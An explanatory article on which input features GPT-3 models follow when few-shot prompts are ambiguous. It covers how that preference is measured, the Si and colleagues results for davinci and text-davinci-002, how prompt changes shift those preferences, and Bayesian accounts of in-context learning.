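# Which features GPT models rely on when a prompt is ambiguous, and how model size changes this

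## What is an underspecified prompt, and how is a feature preference measured?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. The user writes the start of the text, called the prompt. Prompts often contain a few solved examples of a task followed by one unsolved case, and the model's continuation is its answer to that case.

A few examples in a prompt rarely determine the task. Suppose every review marked 1 is friendly, concerns a film and ends in an exclamation mark. At least three rules explain the marks, and the model's answer on the next review depends on which rule it follows. A model's feature preference, which papers often call "feature bias", is its tendency to generalise by one property of the input when the examples support several. Much of the early measurement used GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. The family spans a wide range of sizes,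 so researchers could also test whether larger models generalise by different properties than smaller ones.

### Learning a task from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, uses the term in-context learning for what happens with such prompts. The model picks up a task from the prompt while its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more. Each solved example in a prompt is a demonstration, which consists of an input, such as a review, and its label, such as 1. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or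 recognises one from its training.

They counted it as an advantage of the method that a model is less likely to fit the quirks of a large but narrow dataset. But a small set of demonstrations can leave the task ambiguous. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every demonstration labelled 1 is a positive film review and every demonstration labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The new case is a positive restaurant review. The answer is 1 if the task is to sort positive reviews from negative ones, and 0 if it is to sort films from restaurants. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would also fit both readings.

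In this example, sentiment and topic are features, meaning properties of an input that could be used to predict its label. The demonstrations are underspecified because the two features predict their labels equally well. The praised restaurant is a disambiguating example, an input for which the two features predict different labels. If it were shown with its correct label, any learner that was choosing between these two rules and trusted the labels would be able to tell which rule was correct.

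If the person who wrote the prompt wanted sentiment, then topic is a spurious cue, or shortcut, which matches the labels in the examples but is not what the task is about. The same prompt could come from someone who wanted topic, and then sentiment would be the spurious cue. Whether a preference does harm therefore depends on what the writer intended, which the demonstrations do not reveal. By convention, Si and colleagues treat the label that came with each dataset as the default feature and test it against alternatives such as length, capital letters or final punctuation. Earlier researchers had documented several of these alternatives as shortcuts.

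Underspecification also occurs outside reviews. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a 2026 paper on the internal mechanics of in-context learning, includes a present-to-past-tense task that uses irregular verbs whose form does not change. A pair like "cut, cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the intended task is to name a product's maker, and the misleading demonstrations include the missile Hwasong-6 paired with North Korea, which could be the maker or the country. Compared with prompts that use pairs such as Gmail and Google, these prompts weakened the model's internal signals for the maker task and activated its circuitry for the country task.

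*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) measures how ambiguous demonstrations affect accuracy. It kept the test questions fixed, drew two, four or eight demonstrations at random, and varied only whether they came from an ambiguous pool or from one that identified the task. The identifying pool gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more demonstrations. Some answers marked wrong under the ambiguous pool may be sensible under another reading of the prompt, which is one reason to measure preference separately from accuracy.

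### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

A task can be ambiguous even when every input is clear. The restaurant review in the running example is clearly positive and clearly about a restaurant, but it is unclear which of those facts the label should record. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the AmbiBench set of sentence-classification tasks, contrasts this with a clear task on an ambiguous input. In its example, the task is to find whom "her" refers to in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", which does not contain enough information to tell.

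Only task ambiguity is relevant to feature preference. An instruction or a disambiguating demonstration resolves it. Resolving the ambiguity in the nurse sentence requires more facts about the nurse and the doctor, since more solved examples would at best teach a convention for guessing.

Underspecified prompts still cause errors in current systems. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data-science agents, which are models that write and run their own analyses. One case alters a bike-rental forecasting problem by renaming the column to be predicted, adding a plausible decoy column and removing the text that identified the target. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did not ask which column was meant and built a plausible but unintended target. Its normalised score fell from 0.937 on the fully specified problem to 0.692 on the altered one.

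### h-accuracy

Si and colleagues turn preference into a number by looking only at answers, with no access to the model's internals. Write $h_1(x)$ for the label that the first feature gives to input $x$, and $h_2(x)$ for the label that the second gives. In the running example $h_1$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, while $h_2$ is 1 for a film and 0 for a restaurant. Every demonstration $(x, y)$ satisfies

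$$y = h_1(x) = h_2(x),$$

and every test input satisfies $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer after reading the demonstrations, then for either feature $h$

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } f(x) = h(x)}{\text{number of test inputs}}.$$

With two labels, an answer that disagrees with one feature must agree with the other, so the two scores sum to 1. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

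A test might use ten reviews. Five praise a restaurant, so their label is 1 if judged by sentiment and 0 if judged by topic. The other five pan a film, so their labels are reversed. If a model answers 1 on four of the restaurant reviews and 0 on four of the film reviews, eight of its answers match sentiment and two match topic. Its sentiment accuracy is 0.8 and its topic accuracy is 0.2, so it leans clearly towards sentiment.

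Now suppose another model answers 1 every time. It matches sentiment on the five restaurant reviews and topic on the five film reviews, so it scores 0.5 on both, which is right for a model that uses neither feature. The scores are equal because the test set is evenly split. With eight praised restaurants and two panned films, the same model would score 0.8 for sentiment and appear to prefer it.

A model can also score 0.5 by guessing, by following sentiment half the time and topic the other half, or by failing to detect either feature. The last possibility matters when comparing model sizes. Si and colleagues left out the smaller GPT-3 models mainly because they often did no better than chance on tasks such as natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. A score near 0.5 from such a model is weak evidence that it relies on both features equally.

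Ten reviews are also too few, because coin tosses would match sentiment on eight or more of them about 5% of the time. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test inputs for each pair of features, with 16 demonstrations in the prompt, eight per label. All the answers to one prompt share the same demonstrations, so a large test set can't correct for an unusual choice of demonstrations. They therefore repeated each measurement with three random sets of demonstrations and reported the mean.

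The sum-to-1 property also depends on how researchers determine the model's answer. Si and colleagues compared only the probabilities that the model gave to "0" and "1" and took the larger. Tamkin and colleagues instead counted whatever the model produced. Several models without instruction training often produced a letter that was neither allowed label, which lowered agreement with both features.

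### Order and label frequency

A model's answers also depend on the demonstrations in ways unrelated to the content of the reviews. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model four film-review sentences with sentiment labels. Changing only the order of these demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They traced much of this to the model's biases towards the more frequent label in the prompt and towards labels near the end. When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, recency outweighed frequency, and nearly 90% of the model's answers were negative.

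A bias towards one label mostly affects h-accuracy by making a preference harder to detect. For example, a model may lean towards answering 0 because the last few demonstrations were all negative restaurant reviews. The extra 0 answers match topic on restaurant reviews and sentiment on film reviews. On a balanced test set, this moves both scores towards 0.5, so a real preference looks weaker than it is. Si and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of each label, shuffled the demonstrations, and applied a correction called calibration, from Zhao and colleagues.

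Calibration starts by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", in place of the test review. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but in one prompt with two demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The method then divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on the content-free input. If a review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 ≈ 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative". This removes the model's general lean towards one label, so its answer depends on whether it relies on the review's sentiment or its topic.

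Models newer than GPT-3 can also copy label patterns. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested the OLMo3 models on prompts in which the example answers all repeated or counted upwards (1, 2, 3), but the correct answer to the final question broke the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly continued the pattern, and stayed near 0% on a letter-counting task throughout its training. The 32-billion-parameter model did the underlying task more often, though not reliably.

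### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the sizes of GPT-3

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to do what users ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 this way. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's outputs and used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs of the kind people preferred. Si and colleagues found that base and instruction-tuned models can favour different features when given the same demonstrations.

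A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. OpenAI then sold access to base models named ada, babbage, curie and davinci without officially stating their sizes. EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, estimated the sizes by running the four models on standard tests and matching the scores to those in the GPT-3 paper. The table shows the match on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most likely ending to a passage.

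| Model | Estimated parameters | Its HellaSwag score | Published score of the GPT-3 model of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 78.1% | 78.9% |

EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive but not ironclad, though most later work uses these figures. In an early paper, Zhao and colleagues listed their models as having 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The two smaller sizes don't match any in the table, so their size comparisons should be treated with some caution. OpenAI published no sizes for the instruction-tuned versions, such as text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002, but researchers generally assume that these also get larger in alphabetical order.

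Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun these experiments on the original models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for the four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The replacement base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, have since gone too, according to OpenAI's *All models* list. (The names invite confusion: davinci-002 was a base model, text-davinci-002 an instruction-tuned one.)

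### What papers mean by noise

Claims about model size and in-context learning often depend on what "noise" means. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), for instance, concludes that smaller models are more robust to noise. This conclusion is hard to apply without knowing the kind of noise, because the word covers at least three disturbances that call for different responses.

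Label noise means labels that are wrong at random. If a careless annotator mislabels four of sixteen reviews, no feature of the reviews explains which four, so it makes sense to keep the rule that fits the other twelve. The numerical equivalent is to add small random errors to the values in the demonstrations, as Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) do in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*.

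Adding irrelevant text to a prompt leaves the labels correct, and a good reader ignores the added text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) put a short, uninformative passage before a task in which models choose a pronoun. The models' choices shifted a great deal, and the gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became one of the best predictors of the answer. Simple repetition of that pronoun did not explain the effect.

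Flipped labels are consistently reversed, so every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Unlike random labels, they follow an exact rule, and a learner that follows the demonstrations should reverse its answers. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) varied the share of reversed labels from none to all. When a random half of the labels in a two-class task are reversed, they carry no information about the inputs, but when all of them are reversed, they carry as much as the original labels did.

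In the flipped-label experiment, Wei and colleagues scored answers against the true labels, so a model that is right 80% of the time with ordinary demonstrations should drop to 20% if it perfectly follows demonstrations with every label reversed. A score well below 50% is therefore a sign that the model learned from the prompt, while a high score means that it kept to the ordinary meaning of the words. The test needs labels that have an ordinary meaning. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the film-and-restaurant prompt would leave the demonstrations little to contradict, because the prompt would just be using a different code.

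## Which features did GPT-3 models prefer, and could the prompt change that?

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran their test on two GPT-3 models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned one. Both models favored the sentiment of a review over almost any other feature that fit the labels. On other kinds of text, their preferences differed. Changing the prompt completely reversed some preferences but barely changed others.

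### The competing features

Si and colleagues took their texts from five public datasets covering four tasks. In each test, they set the dataset's own label against one alternative feature, which they call a distractor.

| Texts | Dataset's own label | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from IMDb, restaurant and service reviews from Yelp | Positive or negative | Source (IMDb or Yelp); length; final exclamation mark or full stop; contains "nice"; contains "food"; contains a word in capitals |
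| Online comments (CivilComments) | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race of the people mentioned; length; contains a word in capitals |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Whether the first sentence entails the second | Genre (government or fiction, government or telephone); whether all words of the second sentence occur in the first; which sentence is longer; negation in the second sentence |
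| Passages with a yes/no question (BoolQ) | Yes or no | Question word ("is/was" or "do/does/did"); whether all words of the question occur in the passage; whether the question asks if two things are the same; passage length |

Many of these distractors are shallow, meaning that a short program could compute them without understanding the text. But Si and colleagues took the source, the genre and the people mentioned in a comment from records that came with the datasets.

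Each demonstration consisted of the word "Input", the text, the word "Label" and a 0 or 1, so the labels gave no hint of the task. In the punctuation test, the eight reviews marked 1 were positive and ended in an exclamation mark, while the eight marked 0 were negative and ended in a full stop. The model then had to label positive reviews that ended in a full stop and negative ones that ended in an exclamation mark.

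### Preferences with neutral labels

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the dataset's own label. The rest matched the distractor, so a figure below 50 means that most answers matched the distractor.

| Task | Distractor | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | Single word | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| | Capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
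| | Source | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Comments | Gender or sexuality | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| | Race | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| | Religion | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | Capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| MultiNLI | Genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| | Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| BoolQ | Question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| | Question structure | 34.0 | 68.0 |
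| | Passage length | 37.8 | 74.6 |

On reviews, both models relied on sentiment far more than on any shallow distractor, even though the demonstrations didn't favour it. Final punctuation, for example, fitted all sixteen labels as well as sentiment did and is much easier to compute.

The exception is source, the film-or-restaurant ambiguity in the running example. The base model split almost evenly, with 56.1% of its answers following sentiment and 43.9% following source. Si and colleagues use this example to illustrate their method and write that GPT-3 strongly favours sentiment. Their claim hardly fits the base model, though it does fit the tuned model, which followed sentiment in 92.4% of its answers.

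When GPT-3 followed sentiment, it may have relied partly on individual words like "wonderful" and "awful". *Under the Surface* (2024) compared GPT-3 with people on the sentiment of paired sentences. GPT-3's choices correlated with a simple score built from the sentiment of individual words, and the human choices did not. The difference was clearest for pairs whose word scores were far apart, and negligible for pairs whose scores were close. The single-word tests don't rule out this reliance on words, because they show only that neither model settled on "nice" or "food".

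### Toxic comments

Si and colleagues saw no clear preference in either model on the comments. This fits the tuned model and the averages, but the base model leaned towards two shallow distractors, with 67.6% of its answers following capitals and 63.4% following length.

An even split can mean that a model fails to detect a feature, and results from the second half of the paper suggest this happened with toxicity. In the religion tests, the tuned model agreed with the dataset's toxicity label only 56.5% of the time when told to judge toxicity, but it agreed with the religion feature 90.6% of the time when told to judge religion. It could therefore tell comments about Muslims from comments about Christians or Jews quite reliably, and this distinction fitted every demonstration. Yet with neutral labels and no instruction, it followed religion only 58% of the time, so it seems not to have recognised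 a task in the demonstrations at all.

These near-even scores don't show that the models are fair, and Si and colleagues caution against extrapolating from them to how language models treat protected groups in general.

### Does the base model prefer shallow features?

Si and colleagues conclude that, on sentence pairs, the base model generally prefers shallow lexical features, while the tuned model keeps closer to the dataset's own label. The claim about the tuned model holds in all nine sentence-pair tests, where between 60.5% and 79.7% of its answers matched the dataset's label, but the claim about the base model needs qualifying.

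On MultiNLI, the base model's answers followed the distractor 89.1% of the time for government against telephone, 87.9% for government against fiction, 69.5% for word overlap, 52.3% for length and 41.9% for negation. The strongest preference by far was for genre, which is not a shallow feature. A government report differs from a novel in subject, tone and vocabulary, and elsewhere in the paper Si and colleagues class genre as a simple semantic feature. Among the three shallow distractors, the model clearly preferred only word overlap to entailment. Its score for length is within the range expected by chance on 1,200 inputs, and it followed entailment more often than negation.

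On MultiNLI, the base model's answers followed the distractors 68.1% of the time on average, but that figure counts genre twice, once for each pair of genres. The average for the other three distractors is 54.6%.

The BoolQ results fit the summary better. All four distractor features are shallow, and the answers followed each of them between 58.9% and 66.0% of the time. These preferences are moderate compared with the 98% for sentiment over punctuation.

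It is also unclear whether the base model could have followed entailment. Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering it towards entailment, described below, and none took it above 55% in any of the MultiNLI tests. The model may have followed other features because it could barely judge entailment. On BoolQ, by contrast, the base model's agreement with the correct answers rose from 38.2% to 68.8% when the labels changed from 1 and 0 to "yes" and "no". It could answer a fair number of the questions, but with neutral labels it apparently did not treat the task as question answering.

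Si and colleagues suggest that the tuned model may have done better because instruction tuning exposed it to similar tasks. If so, its preference for entailment and correct answers would reflect familiarity with standard tasks, and we could infer little from it about how the model handles an unfamiliar task whose intended feature is just as meaningful.

### Four changes to the prompt

Si and colleagues tested whether a user could override such preferences. They tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time, and measured how far each moved the model towards a chosen feature.

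They first replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "negative" and "positive" for sentiment. Where no pair of words worked, they put a short question before the label, such as "Overlap?" with the answers "yes" and "no".

Another change added an instruction at the top of the prompt. For punctuation, the instruction was to predict whether the review ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop, and it included which number stood for each.

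The third method added an explanation to each demonstration. A fixed sentence after the text gave the reason for the label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The model then wrote its own explanation for each test review before answering.

For the last change, Si and colleagues replaced eight of the sixteen demonstrations with disambiguating examples, labelled according to the intended feature, without describing the task in words. The intended feature now fitted all sixteen labels, while the other fitted only eight, no better than chance. This would give an ordinary learning algorithm strong evidence for the intended feature.

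The next table shows the average gain from each change, in percentage points. The starting level is the percentage of answers that matched the intended feature before any change. The averages for steering towards the dataset's own label leave out the reviews, where both models already followed sentiment.

| Model and target | Starting level | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating demonstrations |
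|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, towards dataset's label | 39.5 | +11.9 | +1.6 | +14.4 | +12.9 |
| text-davinci-002, towards dataset's label | 59.1 | +7.1 | +12.2 | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| davinci, towards distractor | 46.9 | +15.6 | −2.4 | +14.3 | +18.6 |
| text-davinci-002, towards distractor | 30.5 | +24.4 | +24.2 | +33.8 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which is unsurprising because it wasn't trained to follow them. When they named a distractor, they were slightly counterproductive on average. In the tuned model, instructions worked about as well as label words when the target was a distractor, and better than any other method when the target was the dataset's own label.

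The tuned model's gains towards distractors look impressive partly because it started so low. Its largest gain, 33.8 points from explanations, brought it to an average of only 64.3%. The base model's best result in the same direction was 65.5%, from disambiguating demonstrations. With either method, the model still gave the wrong kind of answer on about a third of the test inputs. The two features conflict on all of these inputs, so the error rate on ordinary text would be lower.

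### Genre, word overlap and punctuation

The averages combine very different results for individual features. On MultiNLI, the label words "government" and "fiction" raised the tuned model's use of genre by 66.8 points, from 28.7% to 95.5%. Meaningful labels lowered its use of word overlap by 3.2 points. An instruction lowered it by 3.8, while explanations raised it by 3.1 and disambiguating demonstrations by 12.7.

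In the base model, every attempt to increase the use of word overlap reduced it. Explanations reduced it most, from 69.5% to exactly 50.0%. A model that gives the same answer to every input in a balanced test would score 50.0%, but the average alone doesn't prove this happened.

Si and colleagues suggest that features like overlap are harder for models to recognise. They conclude more broadly that features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap, are difficult to steer models towards under all conditions. For reviews, the table gives the percentage of the tuned model's answers that followed each distractor when Si and colleagues steered towards it.

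| Distractor (reviews) | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Punctuation was the hardest feature to get the model to use. Eight reviews whose labels contradicted sentiment and agreed with punctuation raised the rate at which the tuned model followed punctuation from 0.9% to 2.0%. An explicit instruction to look at the final punctuation mark raised it to about 15%, though the published percentages for that test add up to 101, so one of them contains a small error. With explanations, the model was evenly split between punctuation and sentiment.

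The base model responded better to the same disambiguating demonstrations, which took it from 1.7% to 26.9% on punctuation and from 1.6% to 64.8% on length. The tuned model reached only 23.9% on length. On these two features, the tuned model learned less from labels that contradicted its preference. It was much more responsive to instructions.

The results for source also qualify the paper's conclusion that interventions are less effective against a strong preference. The tuned model's initial preference for sentiment over source was strong, at 92.4%, yet three of the four changes reversed it almost completely. How hard a preference is to change evidently depends not only on its strength but also on what the other feature is and whether the model readily treats that feature as a task.

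The choice of label words may explain part of the pattern. Labels that named the two values of a feature often worked well, even when the feature was shallow. With "be" and "do" as labels, the tuned model's use of the question word in BoolQ rose from 20.3% to 99.9%, while a full instruction lowered it to 16.5%. "Short" and "long" worked fairly well for the length of reviews. "Yes" and "no" labels after a question, as used for overlap, negation and the relative length of two sentences, had little or no effect. Punctuation is an exception, but its labels were "period" and "other", and "other" describes an exclamation mark poorly.

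Another possible explanation for the success with question words is that the model simply repeated a word, such as "do", that appeared in both the question and the possible labels. Either way, the comparison between features is confounded because the quality of the labels varied along with the feature.

In some cases, a few suggestive words had more effect than eight informative demonstrations. Si and colleagues relate this to earlier work suggesting that in-context learning partly involves recognising a task the model has already learned. Bayesian accounts make this idea precise.

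### Limits of a comparison between two models

Si and colleagues note that davinci and text-davinci-002 differ in their pretraining data as well as in instruction tuning. OpenAI placed text-davinci-002 in the later GPT-3.5 generation, so it was not simply davinci with extra training. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two models on MultiNLI and BoolQ came from instruction tuning and how much came from pretraining data.

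*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, comparing base models with their own tuned versions on sentences with more than one reading. It sampled 50 translations from each model. The base models' translations preserved more of the ambiguity, while most of the tuned models strongly favored one interpretation. This result doesn't transfer directly because the ambiguity is in the input rather than the task. It is still consistent with the comparison of sentiment and source, where the base model had almost no preference and the tuned model had a stronger one.

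The experiment also doesn't show whether larger models prefer sentiment more strongly or punctuation less, because Si and colleagues did not vary model size.

Two models from one company are also a narrow basis for general claims about language models. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models on syntax tasks infer the structure of the task from demonstrations or rely on superficial rules that work only on similar examples. It found large differences among models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families.

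The neutral labels make the prompts more ambiguous than most that people write. Someone who wants reviews sorted by sentiment will usually call the labels "positive" and "negative", which is one of the four interventions.

### Tests on later models

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the preference for sentiment over punctuation is a finding about two models that OpenAI has withdrawn. It is still cited as a general finding. In 2026, for example, Akata and colleagues cited it as a result about GPT models and credited it to Wei et al., whose paper is instead about flipped and unrelated labels.

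The closest later test is in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and a Claude model. These models all accept images as well as text. The test used photographs of coloured blocks, in ten shapes and four colours, with invented names. A model might learn that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then have to name a yellow cube. It follows shape if it answers "dax" and colour if it answers "fep". Si and colleagues' experiment used the same logic, but with eight demonstrations per label instead of one.

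Overall, the models leaned moderately towards shape, as people do from a young age. In this naming task, they did so more strongly when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. The wording of the descriptions also mattered a good deal. Models gave more answers based on colour when an object was described as one "that has color red and shape cube" than when its shape came first. Allen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model trained on human writing may treat the first-named feature as the important one because people tend to mention what is relevant. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied between models and tasks.

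In another of their tasks, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour, all with the same invented name, and had to say whether a new object should have that name too. When the objects were described in text, GPT-4o and Claude did not extend the name to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. They seem to have required both, a rule that fits the examples as well as either feature alone. Si and colleagues' tests required a 0 or a 1 for every input, so a model that had adopted such a combined rule could not have expressed it.

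Researchers have also studied individual distractors since 2023. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) focuses on length and describes statistical biases of this kind as largely ignored in research on in-context learning. Si and colleagues compared length with a list of rival features, but this paper does not.

More recent evidence suggests that contrary demonstrations can still fail to change a model's preference. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could work out which of two things in a passage has a certain property. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, an openly released model, tended to choose whichever came first, even when the demonstrations gave ample evidence for the opposite rule. Most of the other models in the comparison did improve with demonstrations.

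*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* gives a reason to expect instructions and examples to be partly interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers looked for attention heads, small components of the network, whose output describes the task, such as "opposite" when the task is to give antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. When a prompt failed, the heads were typically less active, and boosting them fixed some of the failures. A prompt may therefore name the right task but still activate these heads too weakly. That would fit the tuned GPT-3 model's poor response to instructions about punctuation, although no one examined that model's internals.

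The most direct recent parallel is *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), which tried to change which of several conflicting visual cues image-reading models rely on. Five solved examples barely shifted any of the preferences. To find out why, the researchers gave the models the same examples and asked them to state the rule behind the answers. This is easier than the original task because the question reveals that a rule exists. For most cues, the models could not state the correct rule. For one cue, the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns, they apparently could not perceive the cue well enough. Even when a model stated the correct rule, it did not reliably apply it in its answers.

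## Why would a model prefer one feature when the examples support both?

When sentiment and final punctuation fit all sixteen labels equally well, the labels cannot explain why GPT-3 followed sentiment. The model may have been biased toward treating sentiment as the task before it processed any examples. Sentiment may also have been easier to extract from its internal representation of the text, or the prompt may have resembled a familiar task closely enough that the labels had little effect. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how a model should respond when demonstrations contradict its preference.

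### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trace in-context learning to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography usually gives a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. To predict biographies well, a model must infer from the first sentences that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. If a prompt states that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the concept the examples share and continue with "Polish", even though biographies don't jump from person to person in this way.

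The model's prediction for the answer $y$ is then an average over possible concepts $\theta$, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to dominate this average as demonstrations are added, if it can be distinguished from every other concept. Roughly, the evidence each demonstration provides against another concept must outweigh the error introduced by the prompt's unnatural format. Underspecified demonstrations don't meet this condition because they support both rules equally.

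For two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ and a set of demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

If both rules predict every label equally well, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A model's answers to an underspecified prompt therefore reveal its prior over the two rules.

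But this prior depends on the kind of text in the prompt. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the inputs are also evidence about the task, so a page of film reviews makes sentiment a more likely task before the model considers any labels. The same model could assign quite different odds to sentiment versus punctuation if the inputs were legal contracts.

The proof also makes strong assumptions. The model must have learned its training distribution exactly, the documents must come from simple generators called hidden Markov models, and the task in the prompt must be among the concepts in training. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks did learn in context. Larger ones learned better in context even when they predicted the training text no better, which the theory does not explain.

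### How much evidence should reverse a preference?

Suppose a learner gives the sentiment rule 99 times the probability of the punctuation rule and assigns each label a 10% chance of being wrong. It then receives a positive review that ends in a full stop and is labelled 0, as the punctuation rule requires. That label has a probability of 0.9 under the punctuation rule and 0.1 under the sentiment rule, so the demonstration multiplies the odds for the punctuation rule by 9.

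| Disambiguating demonstrations | Factor in favour of punctuation | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 to 1 for sentiment |
| 1 | 9 | 11 to 1 for sentiment |
| 2 | 81 | 1.2 to 1 for sentiment |
| 3 | 729 | 7.4 to 1 for punctuation |
| 8 | 43,046,721 | about 435,000 to 1 for punctuation |

Three demonstrations are enough to reverse the preference, but the tuned GPT-3 model that Si and colleagues tested still followed sentiment on 98.0% of test reviews when given eight.

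The Bayesian account could still hold if the prior were stronger. The 99.1% sentiment score before the intervention does not mean that the prior odds were 99 to 1, because a Bayesian learner that always gives the more probable answer would follow sentiment on every review whether the odds were 2 to 1 or a billion to 1. With a 10% error rate, the prior odds would have to exceed 43 million to 1 for the learner to keep following sentiment after eight contrary demonstrations. Such odds seem extreme when the alternative is a rule as simple as punctuation, but no one has measured the prior independently.

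Another way is to assume that the model expects more errors. If $\varepsilon$ is the expected error rate, each contrary demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the other feature by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. If those odds start at 1 to 99, eight contrary demonstrations would reverse the preference unless $\varepsilon$ is above about 36%. At 50%, the demonstrations would not change the odds, however many there were.

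Eight contrary demonstrations almost completely reversed the model's preference for sentiment over source, so it does not disregard labels in general. A single error rate can fit both results if the prior against punctuation was much stronger than the prior against source. This flexibility weakens the account, since a free choice of prior and error rate can fit almost any pair of scores before and after an intervention. Si and colleagues measured only zero and eight contrary demonstrations. A stricter test would include other numbers, because under this account each added demonstration should shift the log odds by the same amount.

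### Does in-context learning follow Bayes' rule?

An exact Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as independent would give the same answer whatever their order. Zhao and colleagues found large order effects in GPT-3, so it does not behave like such a learner.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a more formal test based on the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and either predicts the next one immediately or first makes up another 24 flips and predicts the one after those. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so the two predictions must agree when averaged over many invented sequences. If they differ, the model's own output has changed its predictions about the coin.

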